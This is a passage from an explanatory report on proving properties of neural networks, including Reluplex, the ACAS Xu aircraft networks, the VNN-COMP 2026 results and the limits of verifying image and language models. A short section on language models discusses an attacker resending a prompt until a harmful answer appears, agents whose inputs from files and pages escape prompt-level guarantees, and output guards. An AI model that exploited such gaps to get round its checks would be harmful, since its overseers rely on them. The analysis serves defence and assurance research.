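The exact maximum is 0.5. A good solver avoids trying every setting by first allowing the switches to be fractions. Then a ≤ d and a ≤ x + 1 − d, which add up to 2a ≤ x + 1, the upper line of the triangle again. So mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, with a different starting point. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines fast bounds with its own splitting and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

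Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which come from logic, combine a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for arithmetic. The user gives the solver the network's formulas, with each ReLU written as "if x ≥ 0 then x, else 0", and adds y > 0.6, the opposite of the property. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also supplies an x that breaks the property. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such x exists and the property holds.

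### Reachable sets

Another family of tools calculates the set of outputs the network can produce and checks that the whole set lies in Y. In the example, the pair (a, b) stays at (0, 0) while x is negative, moves to (0.5, 0) as x rises to 0.5, then goes diagonally to (1, 0.5). On this path a − b never exceeds 0.5. The tool finds the path by splitting the set in two whenever a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative, so the number of pieces can grow as fast as the number of cases in branch and bound.

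To avoid that growth, a tool can enclose the set in a simpler shape and accept some error. A popular shape is the zonotope, which describes every number as a centre plus multiples of a few shared unknowns. Write x = s, where s lies between −1 and 1. A standard enclosure of the two neurons is

- a = 0.25 + 0.5s + 0.25t
- b = 0.0625 + 0.25s + 0.1875w

where t and w are new unknowns between −1 and 1 that cover the error from ignoring the kinks. Subtracting gives

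y = 0.1875 + 0.25s + 0.25t − 0.1875w,

which is at most 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.875. This beats the interval bound of 1 because part of the shared s cancels, but it is looser than the best linear relaxation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list both kinds of tool. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets, a way of storing many-sided shapes that makes it cheap to pass them through a layer. Tests of a version of star sets for images, which Urban and Miné review, found that the size of the input set affected the running time more than the size of the network did.

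### Why the worst case is hard

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. With two neurons there were four cases, one of them impossible, but with 300 there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check. The practical question is whether a cleverer method can always avoid the doubling.

Probably none does. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as thousands of scheduling, packing and logic problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They did this by turning logic puzzles into networks. Take a condition such as "p or q or r", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula

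1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 if at least one letter is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A puzzle with n such conditions becomes a network that adds up n of these formulas, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the network's output can reach n. (The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, so the full construction needs extra neurons that keep them close to one end or the other.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

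The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to essentially any region of inputs with some width in every direction, so choosing a region with a convenient shape doesn't make the problem easier in general.

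A single input can show that a property is false. To certify that a property is true, the verifier may have to produce a tree with millions of branches, since no comparably short evidence is known to exist in every case.

To get around the result, researchers have examined whether verification is easier for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks described below, which have only five. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each. Such a network can have on the order of n^(kd) linear pieces, and in the worst case no method can do essentially better than listing them all, under a common assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles. Researchers have also examined whether a little random noise in the weights would make verification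 easy, in case the hard networks depend on weights that line up exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that noise gives no such general guarantee, again under a standard assumption. The hard networks in that proof encode logic puzzles in which the gap between "solvable" and "unsolvable" grows with the size of the puzzle and is large enough to survive the noise.

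This does not mean that a network trained to recognise buses must be hard to verify, as Soltanalian points out. The difficulty of a query depends mainly on how many neurons are undecided. Urban and Miné report that the running time of one mixed-integer tool depended strongly on that number and much less on the total number of neurons. For a small set of inputs, simple bounds settle most neurons. This is another reason local robustness is so popular, because it covers only small changes to one input.

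### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The first attempt to verify a neural network, which Urban and Miné trace to Pulina and Tacchella, handled three hidden neurons, and the pair's later work reached about 20. In 2017 Katz and colleagues extended verification to networks of practical use, taken from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was then under development. Its designers had stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes.

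Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which makes 45 networks in total.

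One of the ten properties that the team tested concerns an intruder coming head-on. Written out, X is the set of inputs where

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder appears within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly opposite,
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

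Y is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, which means the network does not output that advisory to the drone.

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies. It extends the simplex method, a procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities that keeps a trial value for every unknown and repairs one violated condition at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU as another condition that may be violated temporarily. In a small demonstration, it checks whether a network that returns its input unchanged can output 0.5 or more for an input between 0 and 1. The program starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. One neuron then has an output of 0.5 but a sum of 0, so the program raises the sum to 0.5, and then the input. All the conditions now hold, so the answer is yes, and the program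 didn't have to split any neuron to find it. Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it five times.

Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit, the slowest in 93 seconds. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and the other two solved none. Checking the head-on property on all 42 networks took Reluplex a total of 7.8 hours and 52,080 splits. That is about 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable cases.

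Reluplex could not prove some other properties. It ran out of time on the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, a property that covers nearly all possible positions and speeds. It found a real fault in another network, whose advice differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow failed for 35 networks. The team decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and used the counterexamples to correct the specification.

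The proof of the head-on property rules out a gross error in the advice, but it doesn't show that following the advice would prevent a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work. The two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would cover 1,800 feet in less than a second.

Later tools completed the same proofs much faster, mostly by computing tighter bounds. By 2021, according to Urban and Miné, nnenum could verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. Researchers still use the networks as a benchmark in 2026.

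### Training a network to be provable

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and yet differ in how easy they are to verify. The example network computes the same y as

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

Interval bounds are now enough to prove the property, without any relaxation or splitting. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so 0.5 − ReLU(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the ReLU of that difference lies between 0 and 0.5, and y lies between 0 and 0.5.

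Certified training pushes a network towards weights of this convenient kind. In the method of Gowal and colleagues, the training program takes each picture, considers all changes of up to ε to each pixel, and calculates interval bounds on the network's scores. It then makes up the worst list of scores that these bounds permit, with the correct label at its lowest possible score and every other label at its highest. If the correct label still wins, the program has proved local robustness for that picture. The loss that training tries to reduce is

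κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

Training fails if this pressure comes too early. The team therefore started with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lowered κ to 0.5 while raising ε to its target. Surprisingly, crude intervals worked better than bounds that take more computation. The intervals are loose for an arbitrary network, but the network adapts during training until they become tight. They also take so little computation that the team could train larger networks.

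The method must give up some accuracy on ordinary pictures to gain provable accuracy on altered ones. In 2018 the best network for small colour photographs still had a verified error rate of 68% for changes of up to eight brightness levels, meaning that it mislabelled the picture or lacked a proof for more than two thirds of the test set. Another approach described by Gowal and colleagues penalises undecided neurons during training, so that an exact solver has fewer cases to examine.

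Certified training doesn't weaken the standard of proof, because a verifier can check the finished weights without knowing how they were trained. But a network trained on one method's bounds may be easy to verify only with that method, so the team measured error rates with an exact mixed-integer solver.

### Guarantees from random samples

For networks that are too large for these methods, engineers can turn to statistical certificates. The best known is randomised smoothing, which replaces a recogniser with a vote. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose that a noisy copy gets the label "bus" with probability p, and p is more than one half. A theorem then guarantees that the vote remains "bus" for every altered picture within a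 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, which can be of any size or design.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the system has to estimate it. Suppose σ = 0.25, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "bus". By the counting rule for failure-free tests, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 0.62. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size R is about 0.4 of a brightness level if spread evenly over all the numbers in the image, or 157 levels if confined to one number. Using 100,000 copies would raise R only to about 0.95.

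This certificate differs from a proof in two ways. It has up to a 0.1% probability of being wrong, so among 500 certified photographs the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 39%. It also applies only to the vote, so a drone that runs the network once per picture, without noise, gets no guarantee. Within the radius, though, the certificate covers changes that an enemy chooses.

Conformal methods give weaker assurance. In the two-neuron example, an engineer could draw 99 values of x at random and record the largest y. If a hundredth value comes from the same distribution, its y will be no larger than that record with a probability of at least 99%, because each of the 100 values is equally likely to produce the largest y. The method only requires the ability to run the network, and its guarantee is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. Kaulen and colleagues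 report that NNV offers a conformal option for larger networks and inputs, and that this option can provide "only probabilistic guarantees".

Now suppose someone has added neurons that make y jump to 10 when x is within 0.001 of 0.3. A random x hits this spike once in 1,000 draws, so the 99 samples would miss it about nine times out of ten. The 99% guarantee would still be correct, because it allows for failures that rare. But a complete verifier asked to prove y ≤ 0.6 would have to find the spike before it could finish.

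## Which models and properties are within reach of proof today?

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. In July 2026 its organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems about 467 networks, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. This figure depends heavily on which problems people chose, so it does not show that verification is nearly solved. Ladner and colleagues published the results for each problem, so readers can check how much the choice matters.

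Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a set of instances, called a benchmark, sets its time limits. In the regular track, the main part of the 2026 competition, these ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to about 20 minutes for the largest image network. Teams chose among three types of rented Amazon machine that cost the same, and most took one with a graphics processor. A proof or counterexample earned ten points if correct and lost 150 if wrong, while an unanswered instance scored zero. The best tool on each benchmark then received 100 points and the others a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

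α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Second, with 2,279 points and 3,108 instances settled, came Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University. Its two developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of it over two months. It gave no wrong answers in the regular track and finished well ahead of PyRAT, an established French tool that settled 2,679 instances. Building a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes a specialist team several years.

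The scores don't measure how much verifiers improved between 2025 and 2026, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues counted 2,575 settled instances. The organisers list benchmarks for tracking yearly progress as an idea for the future.

### What the 94% contains

"Settled" instances include those where the property was disproved. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 instances (59% of the total) and found a counterexample in 1,182 (35%). An engineer can use a counterexample to retrain the network, but for a buyer it means that the network lacks the property.

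The instances also aren't a sample of what armies or government offices need. The competing teams help choose the problems they are tested on, since a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it. Several benchmarks exist only to test the verifiers, using logic puzzles written as networks or deliberately hidden counterexamples. Other choices make the test harder. For example, two image benchmarks exclude pictures that a simple method could already handle.

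Nearly a third of all instances (1,080) come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose text classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each. One of the organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that tries a standard attack and then computes linear bounds, without ever splitting a case. It settled 1,551 instances, or 46%, but got 14 others wrong. On the malware benchmark it settled 149 of 150.

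Many of the properties are also very narrow. The MetaRoom benchmark covers networks that recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved it in 93 of 100 instances. The movements are turns of 0.00025 degrees or shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at ten metres per second covers in a millionth of a second.

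### Size, inputs and what the winner proved

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. "Inputs" means the number of values that the specification allows to vary.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
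| Label small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predict wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Set the flows in a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Detect malware | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
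| Label small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Label small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Generate road pictures | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Label full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters predicts surprisingly little. The largest picture generator has 68 million, but the specification varies only five inputs, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 instances. The vision transformers are about 900 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 instances stayed open. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It calculates from each input how strongly the parts of that input should influence one another, which involves multiplications and exponentials that are harder to bound than ReLU. Even these small ones are simplified,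 with two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. (A tool called ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, but the proposers had removed most of the false properties that would expose a wrong verdict.)

Proofs are most extensive when a model has few inputs, because a tool can then cover every situation in a wide range. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within a limit of 116 seconds. Another benchmark tests whether a safety certificate for a control system holds in every state within given bounds. The systems have two to six state variables, such as position and speed. The winner settled all 12 instances, six of them with a proof. It also proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, but that network has only 275 parameters.

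The power-grid benchmark tests properties close to what an operator would ask for. A neural network proposes how to run the grid, and the verifier checks whether the proposal keeps lines, generators and voltages within their limits, up to a set tolerance, for all small changes in demand around a known case. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 such properties.

For image networks, the properties cover only small changes to individual pictures, and sometimes tools can't prove any of them. Two of the three traffic-sign networks recognise more than 95% of German road signs. For each of nine pictures, the proposers asked whether the label stays the same under changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of these 45 properties, and the winning tool disproved 36. High accuracy on ordinary pictures evidently doesn't imply that such properties hold.

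### What was proved about VGG-16

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, and its result of "18 out of 18 proved" is easy to overinterpret. Each property covers one photograph and a randomly selected set of its pixels, ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Proving the property means showing that the network will not mislabel the photograph if those pixels change by no more than a given amount. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the permitted change, so readers can't tell from their account whether it would be visible.

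α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The remaining three took it between 17 and 19 minutes each, and of the other tools only Vibecheck managed any of them, with one. The 18 proofs cover the surroundings of at most 18 photographs and imply nothing about a nineteenth.

The results on VGG-16, which has millions of neurons, refute the common belief that formal verification is limited to small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that verification becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, which is still true for many properties and networks but not in general.

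Levy and Perl recommend sampling instead. Their preferred tool, RoMA, applies random changes to an input and estimates how often such a change would cause an error. It needs no access to the weights, so a government office can use it even if the supplier keeps them secret. On the ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count is possible, the estimates were off by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But RoMA treats errors as random events, and its estimates don't cover deliberate attacks. It also assumes that the network's scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a transformation, which isn't always true.

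### The price in accuracy

A buyer can ask for a network trained to make proofs easier, but it will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Certified accuracy measures the benefit as the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the label.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such networks with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Four of the networks classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and two classify pictures from TinyImageNet, which has 200. A change of 2/255 means that every number in the picture may change by up to two brightness levels out of 255.

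| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

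Networks trained without regard to provability label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training a network to be provable against changes of two levels lowers its ordinary accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, and a third of the images still have no certificate. For changes of eight levels, which a person would barely notice, the network mislabels more than four in ten unaltered images, an error rate no drone operator would accept in exchange for a proof.

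Progress has also been slow. Certified accuracy for the same eight levels rose from 32% in 2018, for the best network of Gowal and colleagues, to 35.49% eight years later.

Some of the shortfall is due to the verifier. The wide network for changes of two levels has higher standard accuracy than the normal network but lower certified accuracy, and its checks timed out more than twice as often. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, its certified accuracy would have been 74.6%, against 72.6% for the normal network. The wide network may well be more robust, but the unfinished checks leave this unproven. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took about 35 days of computing.

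### Aircraft

Aviation has the most convincing applications, because its networks often have few inputs and its engineers are used to writing requirements. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a study by Boeing and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Engineers applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a Boeing collision-avoidance network.

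Marabou confirmed, as the engineers expected, that the network always turns its aircraft away from the intruder when both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. It also found an unintended case in which the network did not turn its aircraft away from an intruder approaching at the minimum distance. The engineers learned of a dangerous fault and had an example of it to study, which is probably the best argument for using a verifier during development, even when a complete proof is out of reach.

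Cofer expected that networks that take a few numerical sensor readings as input, each with a known minimum and maximum, could eventually qualify for the most safety-critical functions on an aircraft. He thought networks that interpret images could not, because they were too big and nobody could state their requirements. The VGG-16 proofs have since weakened the objection about size, but the objection about requirements is as strong as before.

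Collins has also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on a network that predicts how long a mechanical part will last, and it gave a version of this task to the competition. A maintenance engineer would understand the properties to be proved. If a few sensor readings are off by between 5% and 40%, the prediction must not change much. If the readings move steadily in one direction, the prediction must also move steadily in one direction. For certain ranges of readings, the prediction must fall within an expected range. The winner and six other tools each proved 45 of the 62 instances and disproved the other 17. A much larger Collins network, with 1.2 million inputs, failed all six of its properties.

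In one benchmark, a network uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, and α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties about its steering. The proposers made this possible by replacing the camera with a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. This gave the verifier four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate.

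There is less public work on military systems. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves weapons or target selection, although the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA helped fund the research behind the 2026 competition, and ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft.

### Fairness, rounding errors and video

Researchers have also widened the range of properties that can be proved. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of NNV, the tool based on star sets, that can check fairness properties such as the benefits office's rule about the applicant's sex. An auditor's tests can compare only the applicants in the records, whereas NNV3 works with continuous ranges of incomes, ages and other entries. It reports the share of cases for which it has proved the rule. The paper's examples are credit approval and loan risk, which are similar to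 a benefits office's work.

NNV3 can also let the weights vary, which is useful because engineers often round a network's weights to fit it on a small onboard processor. One test used a network that reads handwritten digits and allowed every weight in one layer to shift by 0.2% of that layer's range, about the error from rounding to eight bits. NNV3 proved that 69 out of 100 images would keep their labels, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The other 31 may also keep their labels, but the bounds were too loose to tell. Varying the weights in several layers at once, or in a very wide layer, makes the calculation much slower.

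Other additions handle video and networks that follow the layout of a power grid. Tumlin and colleagues describe the experiments with these additions as demonstrations of feasibility, and the test grid has only 24 nodes. For the largest networks, such as those that outline the lungs in an X-ray, NNV3 falls back on its conformal option.

### Language models

safeNLP, the only text benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, shows how far ordinary verifiers get with language. Its two classifiers pick out questions that a chatbot must treat carefully because the user wants to know whether it is a machine or wants medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's proposers rephrased every sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It did in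 418 of 1,080 cases. The proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that produces the numbers.

Two recent works deal with language models themselves, but both cover only the answers to one given prompt. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one and repeating the process. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that explores the possible answers and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the property is that the answer contains no e-mail address. If the answers explored so far satisfy it with a total probability of 0.90 and violate it with a total of 0.04, the remaining 0.06 could go either way. The probability of a good answer must then lie between 0.90 and 0.96. The range narrows as the search continues, and it is correct whenever the user stops. Many researchers had thought such a guarantee infeasible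 for a real language model.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. A bound of 2% would prove that the model answers that prompt harmfully at least one time in fifty. Even a bound of zero would not prove that the model is safe, because the true probability could be higher.

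Both results are far weaker than a claim such as "this assistant never reveals classified material". Each covers a single prompt, so the set X in the general form "for all x in X" has only one member. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and small changes to a prompt can change the answer completely. A program must also be able to check the property. It can check whether an answer contains an e-mail address, but not whether it gives a commander bad advice. Even for one prompt, a low probability of harm may offer little protection. If at most one answer in 10,000 is harmful, an attacker who sends the prompt 10,000 times may still have a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer.

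Checking a model's answers instead of the model itself has a different limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers policies so complex that no program can always decide whether a text complies. It proves that no guard can block exactly the texts such a policy forbids if the model can produce any text. A sound guard, which lets no forbidden text through, is still possible, but it must also block infinitely many harmless texts. Simpler properties can still be proved, and capping the length of answers removes the obstacle in principle.

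An agent that reads files and web pages is even harder to verify. Everything it reads becomes part of its next prompt, so a guarantee about its initial prompt no longer applies after it reads the first file or page.

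## What does a proved property leave open?

The buyer of the drone's recogniser would probably like a proof that it never labels an ambulance a military vehicle. This property is usually written as "for all x in X, f(x) is not 'military vehicle'", where X is the set of all images of ambulances. The condition on f(x) is easy to write down, but defining X requires a mathematical rule that determines from the 150,528 numbers of a picture whether it shows an ambulance, from any side, in any light, perhaps half hidden by a wall. Nobody has such a rule, and if one existed, the drone could use it in place of the network.

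A proved property leaves open the specification problem. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) counts it among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. Faster verifiers don't help with it, because the property has to be specified before they can run.

### A photograph in place of a definition

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the team behind Reluplex, gives the common definition. A network f is locally robust at a picture x₀, for changes of size δ, if

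f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ.

Here f(x) is the label and ‖x − x₀‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any single number in the picture. The formula contains one photograph and the network's own label for it, but not the correct label.

If a network labels a photograph of an ambulance "military vehicle", a verifier may prove that it gives the same label to every picture that differs only slightly from that photograph. This does little harm in the laboratory, because engineers know what each test photograph shows and can discard the mislabelled ones before verification. In flight, nobody knows in advance what each picture shows, so even if a drone could run a verifier on every picture it took, the results would show which labels were stable but not whether they were correct.

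A proof about one picture also leaves new pictures uncovered. If each number in the picture can change by up to two brightness levels, it can take five values, so one proof covers a set of pictures whose size has about 105,000 digits. The next frame of the same video is still almost certainly outside that set. When the drone moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, the numbers along the edge between white bodywork and dark road can change by a hundred levels. Albarghouthi makes a similar point about rotating an image, which looks harmless to a person but is not a small change by the usual measures. Even if engineers repeat the proof for 500 photographs, the first picture of the mission will almost certainly lie outside all 500 sets.

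According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers would ideally like to understand robustness around all "relevant" inputs. The paper offers a way to save time by verifying groups of similar inputs together, but somebody still has to choose the inputs.

A network whose label never changed when any picture changed by two levels or less would give every picture the same label, because steps of that size can turn any picture into any other within 128 steps. Definitions of global robustness therefore limit how fast the network's scores may change instead of forbidding a new label. *CAMUS* (2019) describes verifying such a global property as intractable and gives this as the reason researchers have concentrated on the local one. Even a globally robust network could mislabel ambulances, because limiting how fast its scores change does not make them correct.

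### Letting a generator define the pictures

Another approach is to describe ambulances by how pictures of them are generated. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed checking robustness on the pictures that a generative model can produce, instead of on a finite list of examples. *CAMUS* uses a simulator for the same purpose. When a simulator draws an ambulance, the correct label is already known because the user asked for an ambulance.

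*Generate and Verify* (2020) turns this into a query for an ordinary verifier, by the method behind the taxiway proofs in the 2026 competition. A second network, g, draws a picture from each setting s of a few quantities, such as distance, viewing angle and the height of the sun. For the recogniser, the property would become

f(g(s)) is not "military vehicle", for every s in S,

where S is a range of settings that all produce ambulances. When the property fails, the verifier returns a setting, and g draws the exact picture that fooled the network.

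The proof now depends on the generator g. If its makers trained it only on European ambulances, X contains no pickup truck with a red crescent painted on the door. Dirt and blur also affect real camera images. Engineers can allow for some of this by proving the property for every picture within δ of a generated one, but they must still assume that every real picture of an ambulance lies within δ of a picture g can generate.

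That assumption is a statistical claim, as *Generate and Verify* acknowledges of generative models in general. If a tester checked 30,000 real photographs and found that each was close enough to a generated picture, that would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 real photographs is not. But showing the same photographs to the recogniser directly could support the same error rate without any proof. The proof does also cover pictures that an enemy picks within the generator's range, and engineers can reuse the checked generator when they retrain the recogniser. It is doubtful that any current generator matches real photographs closely enough, pixel by pixel.

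### Relations that need no right answer

Some properties compare two outputs of the network, so nobody has to define the correct output. The simplest is monotonicity. For the benefits office, it could mean that if two claims differ only in the applicant's undeclared bank deposits, the claim with the larger deposits never gets the lower fraud score. The set X then contains all pairs of claims, which is easy to write down because the inputs have meanings.

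A proof of monotonicity is useful because it lets two tests bound the network's scores for a whole range of claims. Suppose the office's experts agree that a score of 12 is right for a claim with deposits of £1,000, and 20 for the same claim with £2,000, and the network gives both scores. If the network is monotonic, its score for any deposit in between must lie between 12 and 20.

A proof that a network is monotonic does not show that its scores are useful, since a network that gives every claim a score of 50 is also monotonic. The proof also does not show that the chosen direction is correct. If large deposits mostly turn out to be loans from relatives, the direction is wrong and the proved property forces the network to repeat that mistake.

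Pictures have no such order, since making a pixel brighter doesn't make the picture more of an ambulance. Engineers can require that a picture and its mirror image always get the same label. The requirement covers every possible picture without defining anything in it, but a network that gives both images the same wrong label still satisfies it.

### Proving the whole control loop

The third reply is to specify what the whole system must do and leave the recogniser unspecified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recommends this where single components perform tasks that are hard to formalise. For example, no one can define a pedestrian mathematically, but "the car never touches anything" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds.

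Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the edge ten times a second, with an error of at most 2 metres. The controller brakes as soon as the estimate is 13 metres or less.

The proof is short and does not require a definition of what the edge looks like. If the drone does not brake after an estimate, that estimate is above 13 metres, so the true distance is above 11. The drone flies one metre before the next estimate, which leaves more than 10. Braking therefore always starts with more than 10 metres left, and the drone stops inside the area.

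Two of the premises carry most of the weight. The first is that the network's error never exceeds 2 metres, which is again a claim about all the images the camera might deliver, so the specification problem has come back in a smaller form. The second is the braking. With a tailwind that cuts it to 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs 12.5 metres and may overshoot by up to 2.5. (A monitor that watches such premises during the flight is a common remedy.)

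The approach suits collisions and boundaries. It is much less suited to the buyer's original wish that the system never attack an ambulance, because "ambulance" would itself need a formal definition. A designer can substitute "the system never releases a weapon within 500 metres of a listed hospital", which is precise and provable but protects only the hospitals on the list.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

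Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They call the approach Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
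- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A world model lets a verifier relate a system's inputs to outcomes, whereas ordinary neural network verification can only relate inputs to outputs, such as pictures to labels. For a targeting system, a specification might limit the probability that a strike kills a civilian to one in 10,000, and the world model would have to include where civilians are.

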